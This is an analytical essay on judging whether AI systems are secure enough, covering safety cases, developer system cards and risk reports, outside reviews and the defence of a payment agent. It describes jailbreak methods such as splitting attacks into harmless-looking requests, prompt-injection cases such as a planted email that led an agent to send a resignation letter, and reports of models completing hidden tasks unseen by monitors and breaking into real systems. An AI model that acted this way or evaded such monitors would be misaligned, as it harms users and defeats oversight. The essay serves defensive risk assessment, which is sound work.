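Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each number, and combine the ranges by simulation. A developer could do the same here and report the chance that the uplift exceeds its threshold, which is more informative than 0.38 alone. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* warns that experts who review a finished model may adjust their estimates towards the numbers already in it, so they should probably write down their estimates before they see anyone else's.

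Experiments can replace some of the guesses. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure uplift in studies with people. Researchers could, for example, give one group of novices an AI assistant and another group only conventional tools, then compare how far each gets on a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one. The results would be evidence about p_none and p_pre, but they wouldn't show how many people would attempt the dangerous task.

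Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, for example that attackers don't influence each other, but argue that a developer can choose pessimistic values to compensate. But if every estimate is pessimistic, the model will raise false alarms, and a developer that has ignored several of them may ignore a real one.

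### Harms that arrive before the correction

The one-month period works only for harms that take a novice much longer than a month to cause. Clymer and colleagues say that if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a response within a month would be too slow. They leave such harms as an open problem.

Some cyberattacks may be in this category. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case in which the developer promises to respond to a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack within seven days, with one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to take the system offline. Detection is the hardest to guarantee because the developer has to watch for attacks that nobody has yet imagined.

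The method would suit the payment agent even less. A fraudulent payment can leave the account within minutes of the email's arrival, and the attacker needs just one success, not months of help. The effort needed for evasion still indicates how many criminals would bother to look for an email like the one in scenario A. But no correction after the discovery would bring back the first $50,000. Harms this fast require protection beforehand, such as a person who approves the payment.

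### How much confidence the argument earns

Even if every claim in a tree seems likely, the conclusion may not be. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day example has seven components: three claims that rest on evidence and four about whether the reasoning holds. They calculated that if the components are independent and all must be true, a reader needs to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. They doubt that anyone could reach this level for claims about future events.

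By the same arithmetic, a reader who is 95% confident in each of the 11 end claims in the larger tree above should be only 57% confident that the whole argument holds (0.95^11), if the claims are independent. To be 95% confident overall, the reader would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim.

It is doubtful that the claims are independent, because the same experts may have judged several of them, so those claims could be right or wrong together. Depending on how much the doubts overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. The method also penalises thoroughness, because every extra claim with any doubt lowers the total, even if the writer added it to make the reasoning more careful.

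57% confidence also doesn't mean a 43% chance of catastrophe. If one of the 11 claims is false, the developer has lost its proof that the risk is below T, but the risk may still be below T. Barrett and colleagues compare the confidence to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is rather than the weather itself.

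A developer can raise confidence by claiming less. "The assistant poses no cyber risk" is very hard to support. "The chance of damage above $1 billion in a year is at most 1%" is easier, because it allows for smaller losses and a small chance of larger ones. The developer can also add a second, independent argument for the same claim. If each argument has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1%. Barrett and colleagues still consider it an open question whether anyone can reach the confidence that the most serious harms would require.

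### Objections to safety cases

Some of the strongest criticism comes from safety engineers. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have taken the method's name but left out much of its substance. In aviation, a safety case covers the whole life of the aircraft, and its main argument is that the engineers made sound decisions at each stage, with tests as additional evidence. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and rest on testers' failure to make it misbehave. Clymer and colleagues cover what happens after launch better than most, but their argument begins with an assistant that already has the dangerous capability. A fuller case would also address whether the developer could have left the dangerous material out of the training data.

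Feakins and colleagues also point out that engineers have usually kept safety cases separate from security cases. A test of whether an engine survives a bird strike stays valid because birds don't adapt to the engine. A safety case for misuse safeguards can become wrong without any change to the system, because attackers study the safeguards and adapt.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers who have to show that a model is safe will start to think like advocates, especially if the company would release the model anyway. He would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides. He discusses the objection that developers should carry the burden of proof. If they only have to report evidence, a lack of evidence looks like permission to go ahead, and companies partly control what evidence exists. Greenblatt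 agrees about the burden of proof, but expects that in practice companies would produce bad safety cases and few people would act on the flaws in them.

Barrett and colleagues propose a remedy that works like a trial. The developer makes the best case it can, and other people, some of them from outside the company, are assigned to find flaws in it. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved thought the reviewers found the risk partly because they had not set out to confirm that the system was safe.

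There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer, even in older industries. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of expert opinion, quotes Buhl and colleagues on this point. They add that practitioners mostly consider the method effective, but that critics say it can give false assurance. In the same survey, Clymer expects safety cases to help mostly by making the researchers who write them think more clearly. He prefers risk reports for the near term, partly because they take less work. Greenblatt suggests that a developer could combine the two by including a safety case in its risk report and letting critics respond to it there.

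## Judging the risk statements of frontier AI developers

Developers of the most capable models already publish residual risk statements. Anthropic issues a system card with each major model and occasionally a risk report covering all its models. The conclusions are short, such as "low" risk or no critical jailbreak found, and their value depends on the work behind them. The table lists six questions that cover most of that work, with answers for one claim in Anthropic's September 2026 system card, about whether attackers can misuse Claude Fable 5.1 for hacking.

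| Question | Answer for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Which harm? | Help with cyberattacks |
| Which attacker? | A user of the public model, including one who automates the attack |
| Which configuration? | The public model with its blocking safeguards on |
| How much testing effort? | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests by one contractor, 6,700 prompts by another, and several automated attacks |
| What threshold? | A "critical severity" jailbreak |
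| Who checked? | Contractors looked for breaks, and Anthropic judged the ones they found |

### What 74 hours of testing supports

Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. That second model helps decide whether to block it.

Anthropic says it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels on its severity scale, so this statement would still be true if testers had found a jailbreak one level lower. Anthropic adds that it doesn't expect the safeguards to be perfectly robust.

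The contractor Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly documented software flaws. It got no working exploit from the model alone and found no universal jailbreak. Seventy-four hours is a serious effort compared with the six hours that the UK AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

Failing to find a universal jailbreak in 74 hours still sets only a weak limit on what attackers could do. Suppose a team like this one has the same chance of finding one in every hour of work. By the rule of three, 74 hours without success can't rule out an average search time of about 25 hours. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who began with no opinion should see only a 9% chance that ten more such teams, working another 740 hours in total, would all fail. That is probably too pessimistic, since other testers also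 failed, but the public will spend far more than 740 hours on the model.

### The 11 candidate breaks

Trajectory Labs also reported 11 candidate breaks, and Anthropic discounted all of them after reading the transcripts. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall goal. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit using a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps.

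In this case, Anthropic's policy allowed each answer, but four sessions still ended with a working exploit. A count of policy violations would not include this kind of attack. The June episode with Fable 5 was roughly the reverse, since the output broke the rules but was of little use to an attacker.

In its defence, Anthropic says it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little. The card reports no test of this, though giving the weaker model the same four tasks on its own would have been one. The defence is fairly convincing for old, well-documented flaws such as Log4Shell, which was among the four. It would be much less convincing for an unpublished flaw, because the weaker model would have no public material to draw on.

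Anthropic was also judging its own product, and the card does not record whether Trajectory Labs agreed. Developers and outsiders do sometimes disagree. For example, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an outside claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch.

The other tests support the same conclusion as the 74 hours of testing. The contractor 10a Labs could not obtain anything an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 harmful or borderline questions. In 24 scenarios with vulnerable code, it got the model to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to produce a working exploit.

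Anthropic's policy permits those demonstrations. It also lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 was more likely to block. Some of what counted as a jailbreak in June would therefore probably be permitted in September. A reader who compares the number of jailbreaks in two system cards should first check whether the rules changed between them.

### An independent study of the same models

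*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports much higher success rates. Franco heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The June 2026 study covered Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and a later revision added Fable 5.1 and a new panel of judges.

The lab used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity, and had an uncensored AI model write the attacks. Five language models from different companies then judged the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree that a response was harmful. The revised study gives these rates:

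| Attack method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching through many versions of a prompt | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Rewriting one prompt after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| Rewording the request persuasively, once | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Disguising the request with fixed templates or codes | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The second method covered only part of the requests for both models. Franco calls these rates per attempt, but an "attempt" in the first row is a whole search, with several prompts aimed at one request, so the rates in that row are closer to within-k rates.

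The study doesn't contradict Anthropic's card, because the card's claim concerns cyberattacks. Fable 5.1 can be well defended against hackers and still be fairly easy to misuse in other ways. In the study's cybersecurity category, only about 1.2% of attacks on the model succeeded, and none of those asking for exploit development did. The high success rates came from other subjects, including 46% for requests involving psychological manipulation.

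Parts of Anthropic's card support this. Its reviewers found the underlying model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. When Anthropic sent plainly harmful requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), 5.3% of Fable 5.1's responses failed the test, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. In the Claude app, which adds such instructions, both models failed about 0.5% of the time. Franco tested the models through a programming interface without reproducing a full product's instructions, filters and monitoring, so the study's rates may be too high for people who use the app.

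It is uncertain how much Fable 5.1 has regressed. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two, but argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates for all methods about equally, whereas the rate for persuasion was 18 times Fable 5's and the rate for searching was less than double. This argument isn't decisive, because better writing may matter more for persuasion, which allows only one attempt, than for searching, which gives a poor writer several chances to recover from a bad first prompt. Franco accepts that only the direction of the change is defensible, and that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question.

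The rates also depend on how many of the five judges must agree to count a response as a success. If one vote were enough, Opus 4.8's combined rate for searching and persuasion would be 10.4%, slightly worse than Fable 5.1's 9.9%. If all five had to agree, Opus 4.8's rate would be 1.4% and Fable 5.1's would be 4.1%. Fable 5 did best under every voting rule. Nobody has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand, and the panel judged only responses that an earlier scoring program had flagged, so the rates leave out any successes that program missed.

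Franco also didn't measure how much a successful attacker gains. Many of the harmful responses may contain only information that a search engine would provide. The study is good evidence that automated attacks can still get forbidden answers from leading models, but it doesn't show that the answers would cause serious damage.

### What "low" means in Anthropic's Risk Report

A risk statement can also cover harm that involves no outside attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The risk is that a misaligned model with access to important systems could do something that makes a global catastrophe more likely.

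The argument rests on eight claims, most of them worded as likelihoods. One is that models are "unlikely" to be good at acting covertly, and another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the misalignment not existing.

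Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" in this report, for an unusual reason that it explained in the September system card. It believed that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but chose "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. It had not measured an increase in the danger. The explanation gives no probability for either term, so a reader can't tell whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or ten times.

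Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such incidents in July. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search, despite its size, had not covered. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

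### How METR checked the report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also gave "low" as their best guess of the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

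METR agreed that the risk was low, but the most important part of this review is why. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the rating may not apply to the next, more capable model, though it might last longer if the risk were low because the safeguards work.

The review covered models that existed in July, and Fable 5.1's underlying model was already better at hiding its actions in one test. In September, Anthropic reported that the model completed a hidden task without alerting the monitoring program in up to 22% of attempts. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had done so in 15% of attempts against a weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that its argument was not significantly weaker, partly because it had improved the monitor. This may be right, but the argument now relies somewhat less on the model's limits and more on the safeguards, which METR found less convincing.

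Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they made minor edits after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. Readers have some reason to trust a critical review published under these terms, but a wholly favourable one would be harder to interpret because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

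Anthropic gave METR much better access for its next review, sharing extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that AI will greatly accelerate research, including research on AI itself. METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But it disagreed about how close the models were to a level that should cause concern, and thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

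Outside review can also change a developer's statement. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" standard

OpenAI's main risk policy is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area must have safeguards before release that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

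OpenAI's standard is clear about which harm matters and who decides, but it doesn't put a number on "sufficiently". The payment agent's firm can fail its own test, because a 12% chance of losing more than $100,000 is over its limit of 10%. OpenAI's standard has no equivalent limit, so an outsider who thinks a safeguard is too weak can't point to a number it fails to meet. A numerical limit would be hard to verify for such rare events and might give a false impression of precision. But OpenAI could say in advance what evidence would make it delay a release, such as a universal jailbreak found within a certain number of hours.

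The standard now applies to a model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A reader should therefore ask about safeguards during Astra's training as well as in the released product.

OpenAI has since moved towards safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

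OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It added safety cases to the company's process and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. This is better than a single decision at launch, because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. How much it reduces the risk will depend on whether a reviewer can stop a model from advancing and whether anyone outside the company can examine the safety case. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, so a reader should check which document a commitment comes from.

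### Acceptance criteria in the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about how a developer should justify its decision. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and asks developers to define measurable risk tiers in advance, based at least partly on what a model can do. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If it isn't, they should not go ahead until they have reduced it.

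The code lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, much as ISO does, but it also requires a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may have underestimated its capabilities, and that attackers may get around the safeguards. For a developer relying on the 74-hour test, allowing for such attackers would mean assuming that someone will eventually find a better jailbreak than the contractors did, and checking that the risk would still be acceptable.

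In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic uses "safety margin" to mean that its classifiers block some harmless or borderline requests so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. The extra blocking makes the safeguard stricter, but it doesn't show how far the remaining risk is below an acceptable level.

The card also shows how much a risk statement depends on the developer's treatment of uncertain results. Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it assumes they could and applies the corresponding protections. In tests of political manipulation, a version of the model without its usual training to refuse scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on two simulated influence campaigns. Both scores are within the range for Anthropic's higher risk tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive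 because the test was too easy and its targets were simulated people.

Both objections to the manipulation test are reasonable, and the normal version of the model refused the tasks. But Anthropic acted as if the model had crossed the threshold in the first case and not in the manipulation case. A developer that applied a safety margin consistently would either treat the manipulation result as a crossing or explain why this risk needs a smaller margin. Under the code, the developer has to give its full justification to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

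### What developers disclose about prompt injection

The section on prompt injection is the most useful part of a system card for the payment agent's firm, but its contents vary widely between developers. In February 2026, VentureBeat compared Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 with those of two competitors. Anthropic gave separate attack success rates for different kinds of work, for one attempt and for many, and with and without safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had benchmark scores but no such breakdown. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its predecessors but didn't give any attack success rates. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so a buyer should check their current cards.

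Publishing more can make a developer look worse. Critics can cite Opus 4.6's attack success rate at 200 attempts against Anthropic, but they have no such figure to cite for a competitor that never published one, even if its model is more vulnerable. A buyer should treat a missing rate as unknown and ask the developer for it.

Even a detailed disclosure may not cover the configuration a customer uses. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browsing agent in its Claude Cowork product, with ten attack attempts in each of 110 simulated environments. Without safeguards, 2.6% of the attempts succeeded. None succeeded in "auto mode", which combines probes that look for hidden instructions with a second program that blocks dangerous actions. But Cowork always runs the probes, so no customer uses the unprotected version. A customer who turns auto mode off still has the probes but not the second program,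 and the card doesn't include a success rate for that configuration.

No attack succeeded in any of the 110 environments, but by the rule of three, up to 2.7% of similar environments could still be vulnerable. The result is also limited because these were transfer attacks, developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the model being tested.

Published figures can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that some results in earlier system cards were labelled as tests without extended thinking, although the models had been using it. Anthropic disclosed the error and gave corrected figures in the September card. A firm that had copied one of the incorrect figures into its own risk statement would have to correct that statement.

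## What "secure enough" can mean

A developer that calls its risk "low" or "sufficiently minimized" hasn't said how much risk would be too much. A decision-maker can draw that line in at least five ways:

| Standard | Test | Best use | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack cost | Would breaking in cost an attacker more than it gains? | Criminals who want money and have easier targets | Attackers share a technique, or want something other than money |
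| Expected loss | Is the estimated yearly loss within the organisation's limits? | Fairly frequent losses that the organisation can make good | The estimate rests on guesses, and a new attack can overturn it |
| Bounded damage | If an attack succeeds completely, is the worst result still bearable? | Agents with access to money, data or other systems | The limit has a gap, or many small losses add up |
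| Timely response | Can defenders notice and stop an attack before it does harm? | Attacks that take days or need many attempts | The harm takes minutes, or nobody notices |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Would every further safeguard cost far more than the risk it removes is worth? | Serious risks to other people | No affordable safeguard works, and the risk stays high |

A system can be secure enough by one measure and not by another. A chatbot that anyone can jailbreak in a minute fails if the measure is how much effort an attack takes. If it can only recommend restaurants, though, it passes on potential damage, because the total harm is small however often people jailbreak it.

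### Making attacks cost more than they gain

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft favour the attack-cost standard. They argue that an attacker with enough resources can break any system, so defenders should aim to make an attack cost far more than it is worth to the attacker. They cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can therefore make a jailbreak harder to find but can't rule one out. In January 2025 they considered most models cheap to jailbreak, which would explain why real attackers rarely used expensive methods. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and add that laws can also raise the cost by punishing attackers and requiring better defences.

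Buyers can choose a safe by how many minutes it resists attack. Under a standard from the testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a safe rated TL-15 has to resist an attack with tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe for 30, according to Safe & Vault Store, a US retailer. In the TL-15 test, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers work from the manufacturer's drawings, and only the time they spend using tools counts. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches.

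The rating also applies only to certain kinds of attack. In UL's (2009) list of classes, TL-30 covers attacks on the door and front face, TL-30X6 also covers the body, and other classes add torches or explosives. A plain TL-30 rating is therefore no evidence that a safe would resist a burglar who cuts through the back.

A red team could rate a model in a similar way, by reporting its testers' hours, skill and access, and what counted as success. But a burglar who drills through one TL-30 safe has to spend about as long on the next one. Someone who finds a working prompt injection can send the same email to every firm that uses the model. Suppose finding such an email takes $60,000 of a specialist's time and each success brings in $40,000. Attacking one firm would lose money, but if the email works on 1,000 firms, the search costs $60 per firm.

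Encryption has a more exact measure. A key has 128 bits of strength if the best known attack needs about 2^128 steps, and each further bit doubles the work. At a billion billion guesses a second, finding such a key would take about five trillion years on average. Language models have no comparable measure, because an attacker doesn't have to work through a known number of equally likely prompts, and no formula shows how much work a round of training adds. Users also have different keys, so someone who guesses one key still can't read everyone else's messages. (A better mathematical attack could weaken every key of that type at once, which is a closer parallel to a universal jailbreak.)

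A market might measure attack cost without a formula. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. It proposes that a company offer a reward for every new vulnerability, repair each one and wait for the reports to stop. If a $10,000 reward then goes unclaimed, the cost to break is probably at least $10,000, since anyone who could find a flaw for less would have reason to claim the reward. The company can also show that a rival's product is weaker by buying a working attack on it for less than that amount.

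Schechter suggests that a system that costs $1,000 to break could be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but notes in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Ozment (2004) applies the same reasoning to a whole market in *Bug Auctions*, arguing that an unclaimed reward shows a product is safe only for information whose total value across all customers is no more than the reward. If 1,000 firms each had $40,000 at stake, the reward would have to be $40 million. Ozment thought that the reward was most useful for comparing products, and that attackers would often struggle to turn access into money. An agent that makes payments largely removes that difficulty.

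The market also works only if the flaws run out. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* recounts security expert Dan Geer's 2014 proposal that the government buy all vulnerabilities at six-figure prices, which he acknowledged would work only if vulnerabilities were scarce. Prompt injections aren't scarce, because an attacker can rephrase one in infinitely many ways, as David C points out. A developer would do better to pay for new attack techniques than for individual prompts, if one repair can block many prompts at once.

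Account bans can keep jailbreaking difficult, but they help less against prompt injection because the sender of a hostile email has no account to ban.

### Bounding the damage, responding in time and doing what is practicable

An analyst applying the bounded-damage standard assumes that the attack works. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted content could output anything, including any private information in its input. David C defines the potential impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The result doesn't depend on the red team's success rate, so a newly discovered prompt injection can't overturn it.

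David C relays a design rule from a discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. While an agent is processing material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the firm would let a stranger do.

The limit has to fit the harm. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack, found by the company's automated red team, in which the attacker planted an email containing instructions to resign on the user's behalf. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. A spending limit wouldn't have prevented this, but Willison and Bista's rule would have, because a stranger can't send email from the user's account.

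Safes are a familiar example of the timely-response standard. A safe that resists a break-in for fifteen minutes is secure enough only if a guard arrives before then. For an AI system, defenders must be able to notice and stop an attack before it does harm. The one-month correction period in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is an example of this standard, for harms that take a novice months.

OpenAI tries to gain time by finding attacks before criminals do. Its automated attacker can read the target agent's reasoning, which the company doesn't show to outsiders. This gives OpenAI an advantage over criminals who search in much the same way, but someone with a different approach could still find an attack first.

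"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Employers therefore have to spend more on safety than a simple cost-benefit comparison would justify. The standard also needs an upper limit on risk, because otherwise a very dangerous system would pass whenever nobody could find an affordable way to make it safer. What is practicable for AI systems can change within months, as developers release better safeguards.

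### Can developers solve prompt injection?

Firms need to limit the damage prompt injection can do because developers may never eliminate it. In December 2025, OpenAI doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully solved, any more than scams and social engineering. The company still hoped that users would eventually be able to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. The same month, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised firms to design their systems assuming the problem would persist, and to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

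Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a major software flaw in the early 2000s that better design has since largely contained but not eliminated. David C's argument counts against this comparison. In a buffer overflow, a computer runs an attacker's data as instructions, and some processors can prevent this by tagging each piece of memory with its purpose. A language model has no equivalent boundary between data and instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues predict only that attacks will become rare, however, and layers of other defences could still achieve that.

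Results from 2026 strengthened the optimists' case. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. With auto mode's two layers of protection, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Without those layers, the attack success rate was 3.7%.

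The security expert Bruce Schneier took a position between the two. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader of his blog replied that the paper he had linked to was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might be able to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The second point is a reasonable objection to "impossible", but the models a firm can choose from today lack such a separation.

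Willison's main concern is what happens when an attack succeeds. In June, a month before Opus 5 came out, Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026) discussed a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval. Participants made 6,000 attempts by email to get a secret out of an assistant running on the older Claude Opus 4.6, and all failed. Willison took this as a sign that developers' training was making such attacks much harder. He still advised against any live system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

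By the rule of three, the 6,000 failures put the success rate of similar emails below 0.05%. At that upper limit, a firm that received 200 such emails a year would have almost a 10% chance of at least one successful attack. A chance this small may be acceptable if the firm can undo the damage. The calculation doesn't cover the more sophisticated attackers Willison had in mind.

The argument continued after Opus 5's release, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent, in August. None of a contractor's 720 attack attempts had succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026)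 hoped it had been defeated but wanted more independent confirmation. He also wanted to find practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode. The attack gets the agent to run hostile code among files it has downloaded, and Rehberger claimed that it works 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison later accepted another commenter's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's hidden instructions. The distinction matters for deciding whether prompt injection is solved, but it makes little difference to a firm whose passwords have been stolen.

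*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, in tests based on office work. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but one reproducible success would be enough to show that the general problem remains.

The evidence therefore supports both Schneier's optimism about specific cases and Willison's caution. A low attack success rate may well be good enough for a browser agent whose mistakes the user can reverse. If a single successful attack would do permanent damage, the firm needs a limit that still holds after the model has been compromised.

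### Choosing between ISO, FAIR and a safety case

| | ISO 31000 | FAIR | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Who decides whether a risk is acceptable, and by what criteria? | How much money is the organisation likely to lose in a year? | Why should anyone believe that the system is safe enough for this use? |
| Evidence needed | Whatever the organisation's own criteria require | Ranges for the number of attacks, their chance of success and the loss from each | Support for every claim, such as capability tests, red-team results and monitoring records |
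| Form of the result | A documented decision and a plan for treating the risk | A range of yearly losses with probabilities | A written argument that divides one broad claim into smaller ones |
| Who can use it | Any organisation | An organisation that can express its losses in money | A developer or operator with experts to write the argument and others to challenge it |
| Typical failure | The organisation follows the process but sets a limit that is too lenient | Guesses look like measurements | The writers argue for a conclusion they already want, or leave out a way to fail |

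For a reversible business loss, such as a false payment the firm can afford to replace, FAIR usually fits best. The firm can compare the yearly loss with its limits and with the wages the agent saves.

An irreversible loss needs a different approach. Suppose a clinic's agent has a 1% chance each year of leaking patients' medical records. Over ten years, the chance of a leak is nearly 10%, and a leak can't be undone. The clinic should start with bounded damage, by asking whether the agent needs access to the records while it reads messages from outsiders. If it doesn't, the clinic can write a short safety case for the claim that the agent has no such access, supported by the software's settings and a red team's attempts to get around them. FAIR could estimate the clinic's legal costs, but the patients' loss would be larger than those costs.

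Catastrophic harm requires a full safety case, because there is no useful record of past losses and no one could compensate the victims. The developer should also have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, since other people bear most of it. The cost of an attack is still evidence of how many attackers would give up, but it can't be the only standard, because someone who wants to kill thousands of people may not care whether the attack makes a profit.

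The methods work well together. ISO provides the overall process, and FAIR and safety cases can supply the analysis. FAIR and safety cases also overlap, since Clymer and colleagues' uplift model has much the same structure as a FAIR estimate. If a FAIR estimate depends heavily on one assumption, it may be worth writing a small safety case for that assumption. For the payment agent, that assumption is that employees catch at least 88% of false payments.

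### The payment agent under the five standards

The payment agent clearly fails on attack cost. At the red team's overall success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who gains $40,000 from each success makes $200 per message on average. In scenario A the average is $5,600, or $560 if employees catch 90% of the false payments. If a message costs one cent to send, the attack stays profitable until the success rate falls below one in four million. A real thief would keep less than $40,000 after paying people to move the money, and would risk prison, but the margin is far too wide for this to matter.

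A timely response is also unlikely, because a payment can leave within minutes. Watching for failed tool calls, as David C advises, would help a little. In the red team's test, the payment service rejected six of the agent's 16 payment orders. If real attacks went the same way, the first order would be rejected in only six of 16 campaigns, and in the other ten the money would leave before any alert. A 24-hour hold on payments to new accounts would give employees time to investigate, but it would delay payment to some suppliers.

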